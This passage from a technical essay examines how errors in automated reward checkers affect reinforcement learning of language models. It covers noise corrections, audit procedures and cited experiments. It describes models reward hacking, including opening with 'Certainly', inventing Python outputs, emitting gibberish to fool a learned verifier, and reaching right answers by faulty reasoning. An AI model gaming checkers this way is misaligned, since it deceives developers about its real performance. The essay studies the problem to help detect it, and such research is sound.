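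It also matters who writes the statement. One commenter on the LessWrong essay writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental. This is sensible when a model is rewarded for proofs, because it gives the model no opportunity to create a gap in the statement, though the model may still find and exploit an accidental one.

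## What checker errors do in training, and how to measure them first

A gap in a formal statement, a test suite or an answer comparison causes training to reward a wrong output or give no reward to a correct one. The harm depends partly on how often this happens, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### Random errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the checker as a source of random noise. It accepts a wrong output with probability a, the false acceptance rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false rejection rate. Nothing else about the output affects these probabilities. A correct output then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them is

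(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With an error-free checker, the average rewards for correct and incorrect outputs would differ by 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference matters, and the checker's two error rates, a and b, scale the learning signal by 1 − a − b. If a = 5% and b = 20%, three quarters of the signal remains.

The share of rewards that go to wrong outputs also depends on how often the model succeeds. These are the expected results for 10,000 outputs:

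| | True success rate 20% | True success rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 1,600 | 80 |
| Correct but rejected | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong but accepted | 400 | 495 |
| Wrong and rejected | 7,600 | 9,405 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 20% | 86% |

Even at a success rate of 1%, training moves in the right direction on average, because the checker accepts 80% of correct outputs and only 5% of wrong ones. But training slows by more than the factor of 0.75 (the difference between those rates), because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false acceptances raise from 0.10 to 0.23. Together, these two effects shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs to about a third of its error-free size.

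The signal disappears when a + b = 1, and training favours wrong outputs when the sum is higher. Experiments match this formula only roughly. Gupta and Joshi cite one that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a signal of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

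### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, an acceptance then counts as 1.27 and a rejection as −0.07. Correct outputs average 0.8 · 1.27 − 0.2 · 0.07 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they would with an error-free checker. The developer must know both error rates, and if a + b is close to 1, dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies random fluctuations.

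This correction shifts and rescales every reward in the same way, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both changes. Gupta and Joshi point out that both corrections therefore have to be applied after normalisation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, b. It gives each accepted output a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of b − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0 for correct outputs and 0.05 · 0.2 − 0.95 · 0.8 = −0.75 for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong outputs, which raises that of correct ones because probabilities add up to 1.

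To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model such as TinyV recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If the sample is a tenth of them, each answer the model accepts counts as ten false rejections. The estimate of b is the number of false rejections divided by the sum of false rejections and answers the checker accepted, which treats every accepted answer as correct. For the 20% column of the table it gives 400/2,400, or 17%, which is close to the true 20%. For the 1% column it gives 20/595, or 3%. The method suits rule-based checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer, but on hard questions even a few false acceptances make the estimate much too low.

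According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format. With real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, where the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even though it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

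### Errors that follow a pattern

The four-point test for the sum of squares violates the noise model's main assumption, because it accepts T(n) every time and rejects most other wrong formulas every time. In the earlier group of sixteen outputs, with four S, four T and eight other formulas, the test accepts four of the twelve wrong outputs, so a is 33%, b is 0, and the formula predicts a signal of two thirds in the right direction. This is correct at first, since S becomes more common, but T gains just as much.

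As training removes the other eight formulas, T makes up a growing share of the wrong outputs. Once only S and T remain, the test accepts every wrong output, so a is 100%. All rewards are then equal, so all advantages are zero and learning stops with about half of the outputs wrong.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this outcome, which they call a plateau. They trained the open models Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps of 256 outputs each. They had a correct checker for this task, so they could plant errors in a copy and use the original to track true accuracy. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

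| Error planted in the checker | What the models learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals, at moderate rates | Ordinary arithmetic | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | To avoid the marker | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the true value | To get roughly the right answer | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly" and then reason mostly correctly | Plateau |
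| Accepts any output containing "python" | To write Python code and make up its result | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report single-attempt accuracies of 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors differ only in one word, but the models associated a different behaviour with each word. For the sum above, the "python" model wrote a plausible program and then an invented output of −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

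Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage, the average advantage that all outputs containing the pattern would have under correct rewards. For T in the group of sixteen, it is −0.58. Patterns that were common before training led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared.

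A checker with a lower error rate at the start of training can still lead to worse final results. For the sum above, a tolerance of 10% accepts answers from about 71.7 to 87.6. Egashira and colleagues cut such an interval in half by accepting errors on only one side of the true value. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that a one-sided interval teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

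False rejections did much less damage, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still had to solve the problem to earn a reward, so learning was slower but did not fail. But a model can't learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer in it.

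Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn a plateau into slower learning, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct reasoning.

### Error rates that change as the model improves

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that the false rejection rate of real checkers depends on the model whose answers they check, whereas the noise model keeps a and b fixed. They tested three rule-based checkers, including math-verify, using GPT-4o's judgements as labels. On a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with human judgements. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but math-verify accepted only 92% of the correct answers from models that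 reason at length, well below its rate for weaker models.

This is probably because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are harder to parse and compare. Recognition of correct answers fell to 78% on one difficult set of problems and below 60% on general science questions. A correction based on the value of b at the start of training will therefore become outdated, and most of the missed rewards are for questions that only strong models can solve.

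Huang and colleagues then let a small language model re-examine the answers that math-verify had rejected, and the average score of the model in training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Next they trained the small model to check answers, which improved its accuracy on labelled examples. But when they used it in reinforcement learning, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's ratings of the outputs fell steeply. The model in training had learned to answer with a single opening brace or long gibberish, which the small model accepted. math-verify could not prevent this, because an answer needed acceptance from only one of the two checkers.

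Planted tests did not reliably predict which weaknesses would be exploited in training. Gibberish fooled the small model 20.8% of the time before its special training and 10.6% afterwards, yet only the later version was exploited with gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to exploit the earlier version. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, since the same kind of model exploited the later one. Luck may well have decided which weakness the model found in a given run. One successful training run is therefore poor evidence that a checker is safe.

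### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Real test suites have gaps even when nobody plants errors in them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of these gaps in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, on 250 MBPP tasks. The reward came from either MBPP's original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran the training five times with each reward, for 400 steps per run, and kept everything else the same.

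Training on the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than training on the larger suite. But on 292 held-out tasks, the model trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance that a difference of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless.

Among the programs that earned a reward from the original tests, the share that failed the larger suite rose only slightly, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that 47.6% were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits.

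Two other small models gave broadly similar results. In runs of 800 steps, the share of false acceptances still did not grow, although for one of the two models the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

The bound is less reassuring because training raised held-out scores by only about two points in total. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and a few hundred training steps.

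The wrong programs help explain why the model didn't exploit the gaps further. On most of the tasks Zhang examined, the untrained models already produced the same wrong results. On the task with the most false rewards, all 55 wrong programs were different. Exploiting a gap in one task's tests doesn't help on another task, so the model had little to learn. The word "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every question.

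### Reconciling the studies

Gupta and Joshi describe a case that supports this explanation. In the logic tasks where models listed the labels instead of finding the rule, the checker was an exact program, but the same shortcut worked on every task. Reward and true success diverged from about step 250, and one trained model used the shortcut on up to 74% of hard tasks. An exact checker can therefore be exploited as badly as a learned one if the same flaw is present across enough tasks.

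Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, which explains why several findings seem to contradict each other. Studies that found noise fairly harmless mostly reversed rewards at random. A study that reported noisy data to be destructive used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. The drop in performance grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

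Their main distinction is whether a false acceptance is exploitable, meaning that the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A developer may find that out only by training. Zhang's gaps count as not exploitable because the model's use of them didn't grow, although it collected rewards from them throughout. The conditional advantage is more useful before training, but the developer has to know the pattern already.

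The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a common mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a checker works.

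### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

An answer checker also rewards unsound reasoning whenever the answer is correct, for example when a model finds S(n) merely by fitting a few values. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole output, so it reinforces the bad argument along with the answer.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies correct answers reached by faulty reasoning in the outputs of a model trained on answers alone. In some cases the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In others the model applies a rule without checking its conditions, or an invalid method gives the right number by coincidence. In "miracle steps", the correct result suddenly appears after a passage of confused reasoning.

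Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers still improves reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same probability for faulty reasoning, and p the share of outputs with sound reasoning. For a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

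(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains on average. The same noise model applies, with the answer key as a noisy checker of reasoning. Its false acceptance rate is β and its false rejection rate is 1 − α, so 1 − a − b equals α − β.

The theorem therefore shares the noise model's weakness. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the average advantage is +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for faulty reasoning, but any output with a correct answer gets +0.82, whatever its reasoning. A faulty method that always gives the right answer on the training questions gets the same advantage per output as a sound method that always does. The theorem is convincing for careless mistakes, but much less so for shortcuts that reliably produce correct answers.

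To test their view, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a model trained on answers beat the same model before that training with any number of attempts up to 1,024. A language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how accurate its judgments were.

Estimates of how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning vary widely. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a human check of answers to olympiad problems, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude to judge the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) combined physicists' and language models' judgements of 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions.

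| Study | Correct answers examined | Share with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Right Is Not Enough* | 117 | 50.4% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | The correct ones among 2,000 samples | 26.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | 15.6% |

The shares aren't comparable, because the models, questions and standards all differ. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement, even one in an approach later abandoned, so their 15.6% (24 solutions) may include some whose main argument is sound. Still, none of the three studies supports treating a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning.

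When Yeadon and colleagues told eight language models the correct answer, the models detected 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign of improvement for solutions with correct answers. In another test, seven models were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct. They flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions than when they had the true answer.

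### An audit before and during training

A developer can measure a checker's errors before starting reinforcement learning. The developer runs the untrained model on the training tasks and draws two random samples, one from the outputs the checker accepts and one from those it rejects. A single mixed sample would contain few accepted outputs if the model rarely succeeds. Someone who doesn't know the checker's verdicts then labels each sampled output as correct or wrong.

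Suppose the checker accepts 2,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the developer labels 200 of the accepted outputs and 200 of the rejected ones. Of these, 40 accepted outputs are wrong and 10 rejected outputs are correct. Scaling up gives 400 false acceptances among 8,000 wrong outputs and 400 false rejections among 2,000 correct ones, so the estimates are a = 400/8,000 = 5% and b = 400/2,000 = 20%. The estimate of b is quite uncertain, because 10 out of 200 is compatible with a true share of 2.4% to 9.0%, which puts b between about 11% and 31%.

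The samples contain only what the untrained model happens to write, so the developer should also add deliberately wrong answers. For the sum of squares, these would include T(n), a formula with a zero denominator at n = 1,000, an empty box and a lone opening brace. Correct answers in unusual forms, like the rewrites in Xin's audit, test for false rejections. The developer should report these results in a separate table, since they show that a weakness exists but not how often the model will trigger it.

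A stronger checker can then recheck far more outputs than people can label. It might compare polynomial coefficients instead of four values, run a hundred tests instead of three, or list the axioms a proof relies on. A person should settle disagreements between the two checkers, because the stronger one can also be wrong. Whoever reviews the reasoning should reach a first verdict before seeing the answer key. The key also needs checking, since Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 published physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

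Breaking the results down by task also helps. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and recorded the share of those passing the original tests that failed the larger suite. This share correlated strongly (0.80) with the false rewards each task later produced. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of these false rewards, although some of the faults were in the larger suite.

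The audit should report coverage next to the two error rates, because otherwise a planted answer that crashes the checker looks like a correct rejection.

The developer should then repeat the audit at regular intervals on new outputs from the current model. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions at each checkpoint and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. The two measures diverged at around step 450, so an audit at step 400 would probably have found nothing. If the reward rises while the stronger checker's score stays level or falls, the developer should stop the run and read the accepted outputs.

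### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose the audit finds 300 wrong outputs and the checker rejects all of them. If the checker's false acceptance rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of wrong outputs. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the 300 outputs are independent random draws from the wrong outputs. Planted answers don't qualify, because a person chose them. Ten outputs for each of 30 questions don't qualify either if the checker's errors depend mainly on the question. In the worst case, those 300 outputs amount to only 30 independent draws, and the bound rises to about 10%.

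Even a false-acceptance rate of 1% can be too high. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a hard task and the checker never rejects a correct output, then in 10,000 attempts the checker accepts 100 correct outputs and up to 99 wrong ones. Nearly half of the rewards could then go to wrong outputs, despite the clean audit.

The bound covers only wrong outputs from the model the developer sampled, so it no longer applies once training begins. If one wrong output in a thousand contains a pattern that the checker always accepts, a sample of 300 wrong outputs will miss it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The false acceptance rate is then only 0.1%, well within the bound. But training rewards the pattern each time it appears, and can make it more common until most wrong outputs contain it. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues with answers close to the true value, the false acceptance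 rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The checker's rule had not changed, so another 300 outputs from the untrained model would still have given a reassuring result. A developer can detect such a rise only by checking outputs from the current model.
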